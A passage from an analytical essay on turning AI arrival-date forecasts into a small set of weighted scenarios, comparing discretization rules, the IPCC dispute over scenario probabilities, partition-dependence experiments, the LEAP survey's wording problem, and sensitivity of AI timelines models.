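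Keutchayan, Ortmann and Rei (2021), in *Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization*, call this loss the implementation error. It is the difference between the value of the best decision and the value of the decision that the reduced set of scenarios recommends, with both evaluated on the full set. The 25-50-25 rule undervalues the scheme by 0.82 units, but its implementation error is zero because its estimate of 7.60 is still above the sure project's 7.5. If the sure project were worth 8 units, the 25-50-25 rule would lead to the wrong choice, while Swanson's rule would still lead to the right one. The equal-thirds method overvalues the scheme, so it leads to the wrong choice only if the sure project is worth between 8.42 and 8.57 units (own calculations).

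A funder who has only P10, P50 and P90 can't make the choice without assuming a shape for the forecast. The scheme could be worth from 4.2 to 12.0 units, depending on where the probability lies between and beyond those dates (own calculation).

Keutchayan and colleagues distinguish methods that use only the distribution from those that also use the decision problem. All the trees above use only the distribution, so they have the same branches for the inspection scheme, the book and the monitoring office. A problem-driven method groups cases by how much each possible decision would be worth in them. Two very different dates can then share a branch without any loss of accuracy if all options have the same value at both, as they do for this funder if AI arrives in 21 years or in 500.

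A branch can also replace a group without error if each option's value on that branch equals its average value across the group. The inspection scheme's value rises in a straight line until year 20, so a branch at the average date of the earlier arrivals meets this condition. Two branches are enough, one at 4.67 years with a weight of 0.756 and one anywhere after year 20 with a weight of 0.244. They give the exact expected value of 8.42 units (own calculation) and use one fewer branch than any of the standard rules.

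Keutchayan and colleagues tested their problem-driven method on two difficult planning problems, designing a transport network and locating facilities. It clearly outperformed random sampling and three kinds of clustering that ignore the decision. For the facility problem, it found a nearly optimal plan from a single scenario.

Later research has moved further toward choosing scenarios by the decisions they lead to. *Boiling Down Uncertainty* (2026) states that closeness to the original distribution does not by itself ensure good decisions, and its method revises a small set of scenarios according to the decisions that result. *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Bertsimas and Mundru that measures the distance between two scenarios by the loss from planning for one when the other happens. The same paper notes that some of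 the evidence for problem-driven methods is weak because papers often change both the distance measure and the procedure for selecting scenarios, so either change could explain a better result.

Branches fitted to one decision can be badly wrong for another. A single branch at 8.42 years would value the inspection scheme correctly and lead the funder to the right choice. But it would also make an eight-year research project look certain to finish before AI arrives, when the chance is 41 percent (own calculation). An organization that publishes one set of AI scenarios for many readers doesn't know which decisions they face, so it has more reason to limit the largest threshold error than to fit the branches to any one value function.

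## Equal weights and probability weights

The equal-thirds method keeps the largest threshold error as small as three branches allow, and it gives every branch a weight of one third. Many other scenario sets have equal weights, or seem to, without the same justification. People use "equal weighting" for three different practices:

- Equally likely brackets, as in the equal-thirds method. Each bracket has a one-third chance by construction, so equal weights are correct.
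- Chosen dates with equal weights. The planner picks three dates for some other reason, perhaps because a survey asked for P10, P50 and P90 or because the dates make good stories, and gives each a third.
- Branches with no weights. The author publishes three stories without probabilities, and readers may assume that all three are equally likely.

### Three weightings of the same dates

Lifland's forecast for an Automated Coder shows how much the weights matter. His P10, P50 and P90 in the August post by Lifland and colleagues (June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070) were 10, 41 and 530 months away. The mean wait depends on the weights (own calculations):

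- 25-50-25: 0.25 × 10 + 0.50 × 41 + 0.25 × 530 = 155.5 months, or 13.0 years
- Swanson's rule: 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 41 + 0.3 × 530 = 178.4 months, or 14.9 years
- Equal weights: (10 + 41 + 530) / 3 = 193.7 months, or 16.1 years

These means fall roughly in mid-2039, mid-2041 and late 2042. Moving one percentage point of weight from the middle branch to the late one adds almost five months to the mean. No branch lies within nine years of any of these means, so a scenario set in 2041, the mean under Swanson's rule, would describe a year that no branch represents.

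Equal weights give the mean closest to 25 years, the mean of the curve fitted earlier through all three of Lifland's dates, because they put the most weight on the late branch. But they imply a one-third chance of an Automated Coder by the end of June 2027 and a one-third chance of waiting until October 2070, while Lifland gave each about 10 percent.

A weight of one third on the late branch makes sense only if the branch represents the latest third of the distribution. On the fitted curve, that third starts in about September 2034 and has a median around March 2050, twenty years before Lifland's P90. The equal-thirds method would set the three branches in October 2027, January 2030 and March 2050. Their mean wait is 9.4 years, compared with 16.1 years for equal weights on the original dates (own calculations). The phrase "three equally weighted scenarios" could describe either set.

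If the stories' dates are already fixed, the planner can weight each story by the probability that AI arrives closer to its date than to any other story's, as Xu and Berger recommend. For June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070, the boundaries fall about 25 months and 24 years after the forecast, and the weights are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17 (own calculation). The early story's weight is the same as under equal weighting, but the late story's is about half.

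### The dispute over the IPCC's emissions scenarios

Climate scientists have argued at length about whether scenarios should have probabilities. For its 2001 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used 40 scenarios of 21st-century greenhouse gas emissions, produced with six computer models. The scenarios fell into six groups, each with one illustrative scenario. The illustrative scenarios ranged from A1FI, a world of fast growth powered by fossil fuels in which carbon dioxide concentrations triple by 2100, to B1, a more equal world with a service economy and clean technology. The scenario writers argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them.

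In 2001, the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider demanded probabilities for the IPCC's scenarios. *Climate Change* (Schneider, 2006) gives his full case. At an IPCC meeting in Marrakech, almost all the scenario writers had defended wording that called the six illustrative scenarios "equally sound". Schneider thought this didn't help politicians, who have to weigh global warming against housing, security and clean water. Projected warming by 2100 ranged from about 1.5 degrees Celsius, a significant change, to about 6 degrees, which he considered catastrophic, and the IPCC did not say which part of the range was more likely.

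Schneider asked colleagues who rejected probabilities why they weren't all working to stop the next 10-kilometre asteroid. An impact would be catastrophic, but the odds are about one in 100 million per year, and people set their priorities accordingly. He put the chance of "nasty events" from climate change at one in two or more. He argued that if scientists refuse to estimate such odds, politicians will guess what the scientists think, and that even low-confidence estimates would be better than those guesses.

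He also doubted that anyone really considered the scenarios equally likely. Over the years he asked his audiences whether B1 was more probable than A1FI, and of the thousands of people who raised their hands, no more than half a dozen thought so. A show of hands can't establish a probability, but it suggests that people rank scenarios even when the authors decline to. At least one group of modellers took the authors at their word and treated the scenarios as equally sound, in a calculation that used bell curves for other uncertain inputs, such as the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide.

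Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who helped write the scenarios, replied in Nature that July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess the most likely one. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) gave a fuller defence in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They accept that probabilities work well for well-defined problems, but argue that climate policy involves *deep uncertainty*, meaning that decision makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results.

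In that situation, they see several dangers in asking experts for a consensus distribution. The probabilities may be inaccurate and lead decision makers to concentrate resources on too few outcomes. Decision makers tend to believe whichever experts' numbers suit their own values. Analysts who think their job is to reduce uncertainty may understate it. And people tend to treat any published distribution as a true measure of what will happen, even when it only summarizes assumptions.

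Lempert and colleagues would start from the available policies instead. The analyst tests each policy against many plausible futures, finds those in which it performs badly, and looks for cheap ways to hedge against them. The analyst considers probabilities last, by working out how likely the bad futures would have to be for another policy to be better. This approach also requires subjective judgement in choosing the models, the input ranges and the policies to compare.

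The two sides agree that experts' ranges are usually too narrow. Both cite a statistical estimate of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The conventional range was 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, but the estimate gave a 10 percent chance of 6.8 degrees or more.

### When a distribution already exists

Schneider's case for publishing probabilities is stronger for AI arrival dates than it was for emissions. The emissions scenarios were developed without a probability distribution, while a planner who discretizes an AI arrival forecast starts with one. The objection that nobody can assign likelihoods doesn't apply, because a forecaster has already assigned them. If the planner publishes the branches without weights, that information is lost and readers have to guess what the forecaster thinks, as Schneider feared.

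Brackets also remove the technical objection that any single scenario strictly has zero probability. Schneider conceded this point and wanted probabilities for the broader storylines instead.

The worry about treating a distribution as fact still applies. Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved at least a year earlier between August and November 2026, so weights taken from the August curve were soon out of date. Forecasters also disagree about the distribution, which is part of what Lempert and colleagues mean by deep uncertainty. Curves fitted to the August dates give about a 78 percent chance of an Automated Coder before January 2029 for Kokotajlo, 50 percent for Halstead and 38 percent for Lifland (own calculation).

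A planner can deal with this disagreement by working out the weight at which the decision would change. Suppose a crash programme is worth 12 units if an Automated Coder arrives before January 2029 and 4 units if it arrives later, while a slower programme is worth 6 units in either case. If p is the weight of the early bracket, the crash programme is better when

12p + 4(1 − p) > 6, or p > 0.25

All three forecasts are above 25 percent, so the planner can choose the crash programme without deciding which forecast is right. If the slower programme were worth 8 units, the threshold would be 50 percent. The crash programme would then be better under Kokotajlo's forecast, the slower one would be better under Lifland's, and the two would be equally good under Halstead's (own calculations). The planner needs a better estimate of the weight only in this second case.

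The method that Lempert and colleagues recommend requires one or more distributions to compare with the threshold, so it is a useful check on probability weights but gives no reason to replace them with equal ones. They mention using a uniform distribution over a large set of scenarios to summarize results, but they distinguish this from a factual statement about how likely the scenarios are.

### How categories pull probabilities toward equal shares

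A planner without a distribution might write the scenarios first and then ask experts how likely each one is. Experiments show that the answers depend on how the planner divides the possibilities, an effect psychologists call *partition dependence*.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found the effect in five studies, including one on leading decision analysts. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe the designs. Members of the Decision Analysis Society assigned probabilities to five ranges for the society's membership in five years. For half of them, only the last range was above 1,000; for the other half, four of the five were. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12 percent in the first group and 27 percent in the second.

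In another study, MBA students trained in probability and decision trees judged where the Jakarta stock index and the NASDAQ would close at the end of the year. Each student saw four ranges for each index. For one index, a single range covered everything up to 4,000, and for the other, three ranges covered that span. The last digit of the student's phone number determined which index got which set. The students knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index, with a median self-rating of 0 out of 10, but rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7.

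| Event | Median when one range covers it | Median when several ranges cover it | Equal shares would give | Pull toward equal shares (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% | 27% (four ranges) | 20% and 80% | 25% |
| NASDAQ closes at 4,000 or below | 25% | 50% (three ranges) | 25% and 75% | 50% |
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% (three ranges) | 25% and 75% | 100% |

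Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, study a model in which the stated probability is a weighted average of the two:

stated probability = k × equal share + (1 − k) × underlying belief

The last column of the table gives estimates of k. For the society's membership, the two medians give 12 = 20k + (1 − k)b and 27 = 80k + (1 − k)b, where b is the underlying belief in percent. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 15 = 60k, so k is 0.25 and b is about 9 percent. The estimate is rough because the medians come from different people, but it suggests that even decision analysts judging their own society let the list of categories determine a quarter of their answer.

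An older explanation was that people think more about possibilities that someone has named for them. It goes back to a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who used fault trees to ask people why a car might fail to start. When they removed some causes from the list, people moved only part of the missing probability to "all other causes" and spread the rest over the causes still listed. Fox and Clemen tested the explanation by asking people which business school would top a ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford inside the category "a school other than Wharton" did not raise the probability people gave it, but giving each school its own category did. Reminders alone therefore can't explain the effect of the number of categories.

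Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four 2003 studies of a related manipulation with 603 Americans recruited online and found smaller effects. These studies changed the wording of a question instead of the list of answers. One version asks for the chance that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two outcomes (it will or it won't). The other asks for the chance that the hottest day will be Sunday, which suggests seven. The median answers were 24 and 15 percent, compared with 30 and 15 percent in the original.

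Ding and Feldman also found a difference when people judged a job applicant's chances after reading part of a recommendation letter, with medians of 70 and 50 percent. But they found no clear effect for a question about share prices, and none on a choice between a safe payment and a bet. In the original study, 23 percent took the bet under one wording and 11 percent under the other, compared with 21 and 24 percent in the replication. People's stated probabilities may therefore shift more than their decisions.

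Markets don't necessarily remove the bias. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (*How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, 2013) looked for it in prediction markets, where traders buy and sell bets on future events. According to The Journalist's Resource, 192 people in the laboratory experiment traded bets on financial, sports and weather outcomes. The researchers divided each outcome into four intervals, then merged the lowest two for one group of traders and the highest two for another. They concluded that such framing affects market prices as well as individual judgements.

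For AI scenarios, the effect would mostly inflate the weight of unlikely branches. If an expert believes a late scenario has a 10 percent chance, and a planner presents it as one of three scenarios, then with k at 0.25 the expert would report 0.25 × 33.3 + 0.75 × 10, or about 16 percent. If the planner then split the late scenario into two, making four scenarios in total, the expert's combined probability for the two late ones would rise to 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10, or 20 percent (own calculations). Forecasters who know little about the subject would give answers even closer to equal shares.

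To keep the choice of branches from influencing experts' probabilities, a planner can elicit the cumulative distribution first, then choose the branches and read their weights off the curve. Asking for P10, P50 and P90 avoids listing categories, though the wording of these questions also affects the answers. A planner who must ask about categories can divide the same range differently for different experts and compare their answers, as Fox and Clemen did.

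With equally likely brackets, readers who forget the published weights or move toward equal weights also still end up with the correct ones. With extended Pearson-Tukey, the same shift would raise the late branch from 18.5 percent toward 33 percent. None of these experiments tested people who had read a published set of scenarios, so the size of the shift among such readers is unknown.

### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

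The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose AGI dates appeared earlier, also answered a question about three ready-made scenarios in its first survey in 2025. Each described what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, about as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost. The scenarios covered only capabilities, so slow adoption or regulation did not count.

In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, write literature reviews like a capable PhD student, and produce a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, but humans still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outperforms every human software engineer, finds new cures for cancer, and does years of research in days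 or weeks. A moderate scenario lies between them.

The institute originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent, which leaves 49 percent for the moderate one. Critics raised two objections.

One criticism was that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, and respondents had no option for anything slower. A critic described it as nearly AGI and noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032. One of the report's authors replied that respondents to the institute's survey had to pick the scenario that best matched reality, so the slow one included every slower outcome. Some panelists had said that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The institute had tested a version with a section on current capabilities, but longer surveys make people's answers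 worse.

The software part of this objection has weakened since the critic made it in November 2025. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic employees estimated that AI made their coding four times as fast. Lifland and colleagues, who cite the survey, think the employees probably overestimate the speedup.

The "best match" rule makes the three scenarios cover every outcome, much as optimal quantization assigns every date to the nearest branch. But the slow scenario describes the fast end of the outcomes it has to represent, which extend down to no progress at all. A planner who set the late branch of an arrival forecast at the earliest date in its bracket would mislead readers in the same way, even if the branch had the right weight.

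Partition dependence is another reason the missing option matters. If the panel's answers were pulled toward equal shares as strongly as the decision analysts' were (k = 0.25), the figures without that pull would be 26, 54 and 20 percent for slow, moderate and rapid. Splitting the slow scenario into "slow" and "almost no progress" would then raise the combined share of the two slow options from 28 to 32 percent and lower the rapid share from 23 to 21 percent (own calculations). Nobody has tested this on the panel, and the shifts are small compared with the experts' disagreements.

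The other objection was more serious because it meant the published percentages weren't probabilities. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A respondent who expected 30 percent of them to choose the slow scenario would answer 30, whether they were 51 or 99 percent sure of it. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

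Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be halfway between slow and moderate, so that the panel splits evenly. Another expects a unanimous panel but gives each scenario an even chance. Both expect an average of 50 percent of the votes for each scenario, although only the first is certain of the outcome. An expert who reports the most likely result instead of the average would answer 100 percent for a scenario with only a 51 percent chance of winning every vote. The answers equal the scenarios' probabilities only if respondents report averages and expect the panel to be unanimous whatever happens.

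The institute's author at first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that the panel's later judgement would stand in for the truth, and agreed only to add that each scenario was the best match. By 2 December 2025, the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected its announcement of the survey in the same way.

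A planner therefore can't use 28, 49 and 23 percent as branch weights. Giving each scenario a weight of one third would be no better, since the survey provides no evidence that the three are equally likely. To get weights, the institute would have to ask each expert for the probability that each scenario will be the best match.

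## How many branches to use and where to split them

For a planner with an arrival forecast, each extra branch makes the tree more accurate but adds another story to write or another set of paths to evaluate. LEAP's three scenarios involved the same trade-off. Critics wanted a fourth for slower progress, while the institute worried that a longer survey would get worse answers.

### What a fourth or fifth branch buys

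For deadlines, the gain follows from a limit that Berger and Xu prove. If the branches are placed at the medians of N equally likely brackets, the largest threshold error is at most 1/(2N). With four branches, those medians are P12.5, P37.5, P62.5 and P87.5, and the limit is 12.5 percentage points. The table applies this rule to the example distribution with log-spread 1 (own calculations).

| Equally likely brackets | Largest threshold error (points) | Error in mean | Error in variance | Paths with four such uncertainties |
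|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 | −19% | −81% | 81 |
| 4 | 12.5 | −15% | −75% | 256 |
| 5 | 10 | −13% | −70% | 625 |
| 10 | 5 | −8% | −56% | 10,000 |

A planner who cares about matching moments can instead use the four-point sets that Bickel and colleagues publish for lognormals. These sets use P10, the mode, P50 and P95, with weights that depend on the log-spread. At a log-spread of 0.5 the weights are 0.151, 0.265, 0.378 and 0.206, and at 0.75 they are 0.186, 0.235, 0.357 and 0.222. Both sets match the mean and variance almost exactly, but their largest threshold errors are 29 and 28 points, hardly better than extended Pearson-Tukey with three branches. The set for a log-spread of 1 has a largest error of 55 points (own calculations).

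The best place for an extra branch therefore depends on its purpose. Suppose the brackets hold 25, 50 and 25 percent of the probability. If the branches are at the bracket medians, halving the middle bracket cuts the largest threshold error from 25 to 12.5 percentage points. If they are at the bracket means, the same split recovers at most 2 of the 63 units of variance that the tree has lost. Splitting the late bracket at P95 instead gives branches at 15.2 and 42.8 years, with weights of 0.20 and 0.05. The variance is then 28 percent too low instead of 54 percent, but a single middle date still carries half the probability (own calculations).

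Adding branches to every uncertainty increases the number of paths faster than it improves accuracy. A tree with three branches on each of k uncertainties has 3^k paths, or 729 for six uncertainties. Using six branches on each instead of three halves the largest threshold error for each quantity but multiplies the number of paths by 2^k, which is 64 here. Adding a fourth branch to the arrival date alone gives only 4 × 3⁵, or 972 paths. Another written scenario is worth the effort only if it would lead some reader to act differently.

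### Forecasts that mix two accounts

Extra branches help little if they fall on dates when AI is unlikely to arrive. This can happen when a forecaster is unsure whether AI will speed up AI research enough for progress to accelerate, or whether this feedback will be too weak and progress will stay slow. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* separates the two cases with a parameter called r. After AI has automated AI research, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The value of r depends on how quickly researchers use up the easy improvements and how much they get in each other's way when more of them work in parallel.

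Suppose the two accounts are equally likely. The fast account has a median of 2 years and the slow one a median of 20, and both are lognormal with a log-spread of 0.4. The combined median is √(2 × 20), or 6.3 years, but the chance that AI arrives between 5 and 8 years from now is only 1 percent. Extended Pearson-Tukey would still put 63 percent of the weight on a branch at 6.3 years, for the same reason that fixed rules fail on U-shaped distributions. The median is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. It falls to 3.4 years if the planner gives the fast account 55 percent, and rises to 11.7 years if the planner gives it 45 percent (own calculations).

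In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep to the faster trend of the previous year or return to the older, slower one. Benjamin Todd, a writer who also forecasts for LEAP, reports that he often chose a figure halfway between the two (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Progress stayed on the faster trend, so those forecasts were too low.

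The alternative is to branch first on the account and then on the date within each account. With two equally likely brackets per account, the fast account has branches at 1.5 and 2.6 years and the slow one at 15.3 and 26.2 years, each with a weight of 0.25. If the planner later gives the fast account 60 percent, the weights become 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the dates do not change. Cutting the combined curve into four equally likely brackets gives the same dates at first, but the change to 60 percent would move the third branch from 15.3 to 10.8 years, into the gap between the accounts (own calculations).

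Sometimes the two peaks come from an oversimplified model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence. With Lifland's inputs, AI's growing skill at choosing experiments is enough by itself to make each doubling of research speed faster than the last in 38 percent of runs. The model still gives very fast and very slow transitions less probability than the group's earlier one did, because it also includes growth in computing power, which keeps AI improving even where this feedback is weak. A planner should therefore check that the two groups of runs produce separate dates before splitting the branches 38 to 62.

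### One parameter, 2028 or 2049

METR reports in its February 2026 note that one parameter of the AI Futures Project's model could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The model then relied on the *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human. The parameter, called the doubling difficulty growth factor, sets how hard each doubling of the time horizon is compared with the one before. At 1, all doublings are equally hard and the trend is exponential. Each doubling is easier than the last if the factor is below 1 and harder if it is above 1.

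A simplified version shows why this matters so much. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes g times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

d × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g) months, or d × n if g is 1

Suppose AI can now do 3-hour tasks, an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of about 100 years of full-time work, and the first doubling takes 5 months. That requires 16 doublings (own calculations):

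- g = 0.9: 41 months, or 3.4 years
- g = 1: 80 months, or 6.7 years
- g = 1.1: 180 months, or 15 years

With g at 0.9, the total can never exceed 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50 months, however long a time horizon is required. With g at 1.1, the total depends heavily on the required horizon. A horizon of one working month would require about 6 doublings, which would take only 39 months. Kokotajlo wrote in the project's December 2025 post that it was uncertain whether a month would be enough or 100 years would be needed.

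The actual model measures difficulty in *effective compute*, training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It assumes that computing power grows more slowly in later years, so hard doublings take even longer on the calendar. The effect's size also depends on the other inputs. According to the AI Futures Project, an exponential trend combined with Kokotajlo's other estimates gave 2034, five years later than his preferred setting. It gave 2030 with the faster doubling time of recent years. METR's 21-year range therefore shows how sensitive the model can be, but not how likely either date is.

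The factor can also take intermediate values, so it creates two peaks only if the planner thinks those values are unlikely. It is still a good candidate for the first split, because a planner who branches on it knows which evidence would change the branch weights.

METR thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the factor precisely, and it left the factor out of its own, simpler model. It then tested the model by fixing one input at a time while drawing the others at random. The two inputs that delayed the date most were how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how slowly gains in capability turn into automated work. The date moved past 2036 only when both were high. Planners can run the same test on any timelines model to find the inputs worth splitting on.

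In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reduced their reliance on time horizon by adding two other ways to estimate what an Automated Coder requires, one based on coding uplift and one on AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the model combined the results. A planner could first split the distribution by method, using those weights. This split would add little for Kokotajlo, because he got nearly the same date from all three methods.

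### What has to move with the date

A branch that changes only the date can describe an impossible world. METR assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly, with the yearly factor falling from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. On that path, a branch set in 2035 should assume about 27 times as much computing power as one set in 2030 (own calculation). In METR's runs, the computing power available to each human or AI coder is much lower than today if automation comes around 2030 and about the same as today if it comes around 2035, so developers in the earlier branch would have less per coder for experiments.

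The reason for a late arrival also matters. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the time horizon as a function of A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. The rate at which A improves is proportional to

A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments, β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. A shortage of compute delays AI twice, through smaller training runs and through slower progress on algorithms. If AI arrives late for this reason, the world has relatively little computing power when it does. If it arrives late because ideas were hard to find, the world has plenty. Two stories set in the same year may need quite different accounts of what happens next.

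Forecasters disagree about how the arrival date relates to the speed of later progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, early arrival tends to go with rapid progress afterwards. Research speeds up at least as sharply as the model behind *AI 2027* assumed in 35 percent of runs where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, compared with 17 percent of all runs. Kokotajlo partly suspects that late arrival would also bring very rapid progress, because so much computing power would have built up by then. A planner who is unsure can give the late date two branches, one with rapid progress afterwards and one with slower progress.

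Giving each arrival date one matching level of computing power also keeps the tree small, with three paths for three dates. If the planner instead treats date and computing power as independent, three dates and three levels make nine paths, including one in which AI arrives next year with the computing power of 2040.

### Errors in the branches and errors in the forecast

In *Discretization Precision and Assessment Error* (2017), Hammond and Bickel found that forecast errors are usually much larger than the differences between discretization methods for the mean, but not for the variance and higher moments. They therefore advise using the best method even with an imperfect forecast. Many analysts instead use the same method for everything because they assume that forecast errors are much larger than any difference between methods. Researchers at UT Austin suggest future work on other types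 of distribution, such as the lognormal, on how much the choice of method matters in particular decisions, and on how errors build up when a tree contains several discretized quantities.

In the example distribution, choosing 25-50-25 instead of extended Pearson-Tukey lowers the estimated mean as much as shortening every wait by 10 percent would, and lowers the variance as much as shortening every wait by 26 percent would (own calculations). Recent forecasts have shifted by more than that. Between August and November 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher went from the end of 2028 to some point in 2027. Measured from the November post, this cut the remaining wait from about 26 months to at most 14 (own calculation).

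Todd looked at how such forecasts had turned out over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What those leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18. Todd's own LEAP forecasts had been more bullish than most. Three results fell within Todd's stated ranges, and the other two were far above them:

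| Benchmark | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

The largest miss was on when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026.

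One early arrival cannot prove a forecast wrong. Under a lognormal distribution with a median of 29 years and a log-spread of 2, AI would have had about an 8 percent chance of succeeding that soon (own calculation). A series of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence, but these misses are not independent because faster AI progress raises every benchmark at once. Not every forecast erred in that direction. Todd's estimate of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and events have moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Eighteen months is also too short for Todd's results to test the late tails.

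For a particular decision, a planner can directly compare error from the discretization method with error in the forecast. For the funder choosing between the inspection scheme and a sure 7.5 units, extended Pearson-Tukey led to the wrong choice, so switching methods was worthwhile. Swanson's rule led to the right choice, and a more exact figure would not have changed it. But if the median wait is 3.8 years instead of 5, the sure project becomes the better choice (own calculation). Once a reasonable method gives the right choice for the current forecast, the funder should spend any remaining time on whether the forecast could be off by 14 months.

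### When to redraw the branches

Each branch stands for a whole bracket of arrival dates, so it does not fail when its own date passes. Under the equal-thirds method, the early branch of the example distribution is at 1.9 years, but its bracket runs to 3.25 years. If AI has not arrived by 3.25 years, the planner should drop that branch and give the other two a weight of one half each. The largest threshold error is then 25 points, large enough to justify cutting the remaining distribution into three new brackets (own calculations).

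If progress runs steadily ahead of or behind the forecast, the planner can rescale the dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. The scenario's last events come at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, they would come 32 / 0.65, or 49, months after publication, in May 2029 (own calculation). This agrees with their estimate of mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delay.

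When the tree branches on the cause, new evidence may change only the branches' probabilities. In the two-account example, a speed-up that was ten times as likely under the fast account as under the slow one would raise the fast account's probability from 50 to 91 percent, while the dates within each account could stay much the same. Four years without AI would cut that probability from 50 to 4 percent (own calculations).

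Reweighting is not enough when the evidence was unlikely under every account. This happened in November 2026, when AI was speeding up progress far more than Lifland and colleagues had expected. They looked for faults in their model but could not settle on an explanation. A planner then needs a new forecast before drawing any branches, because the surviving runs may share the model's fault.

Replacing a finished story takes much longer than changing its weight, so a planner may want to keep the old dates for a while. Suppose the equal-thirds stories are set at 1.9, 5 and 13.2 years, and a revised forecast then halves every wait. If each story gets the probability of the dates closest to it, the early one now has almost two thirds of the weight and the late one a tenth. With that much weight on one story, the threshold error is at least 31 percentage points, up from 16.7 (own calculations).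 The planner should then split the early bracket and write a second early story, and could drop the late one if no decision depends on it.
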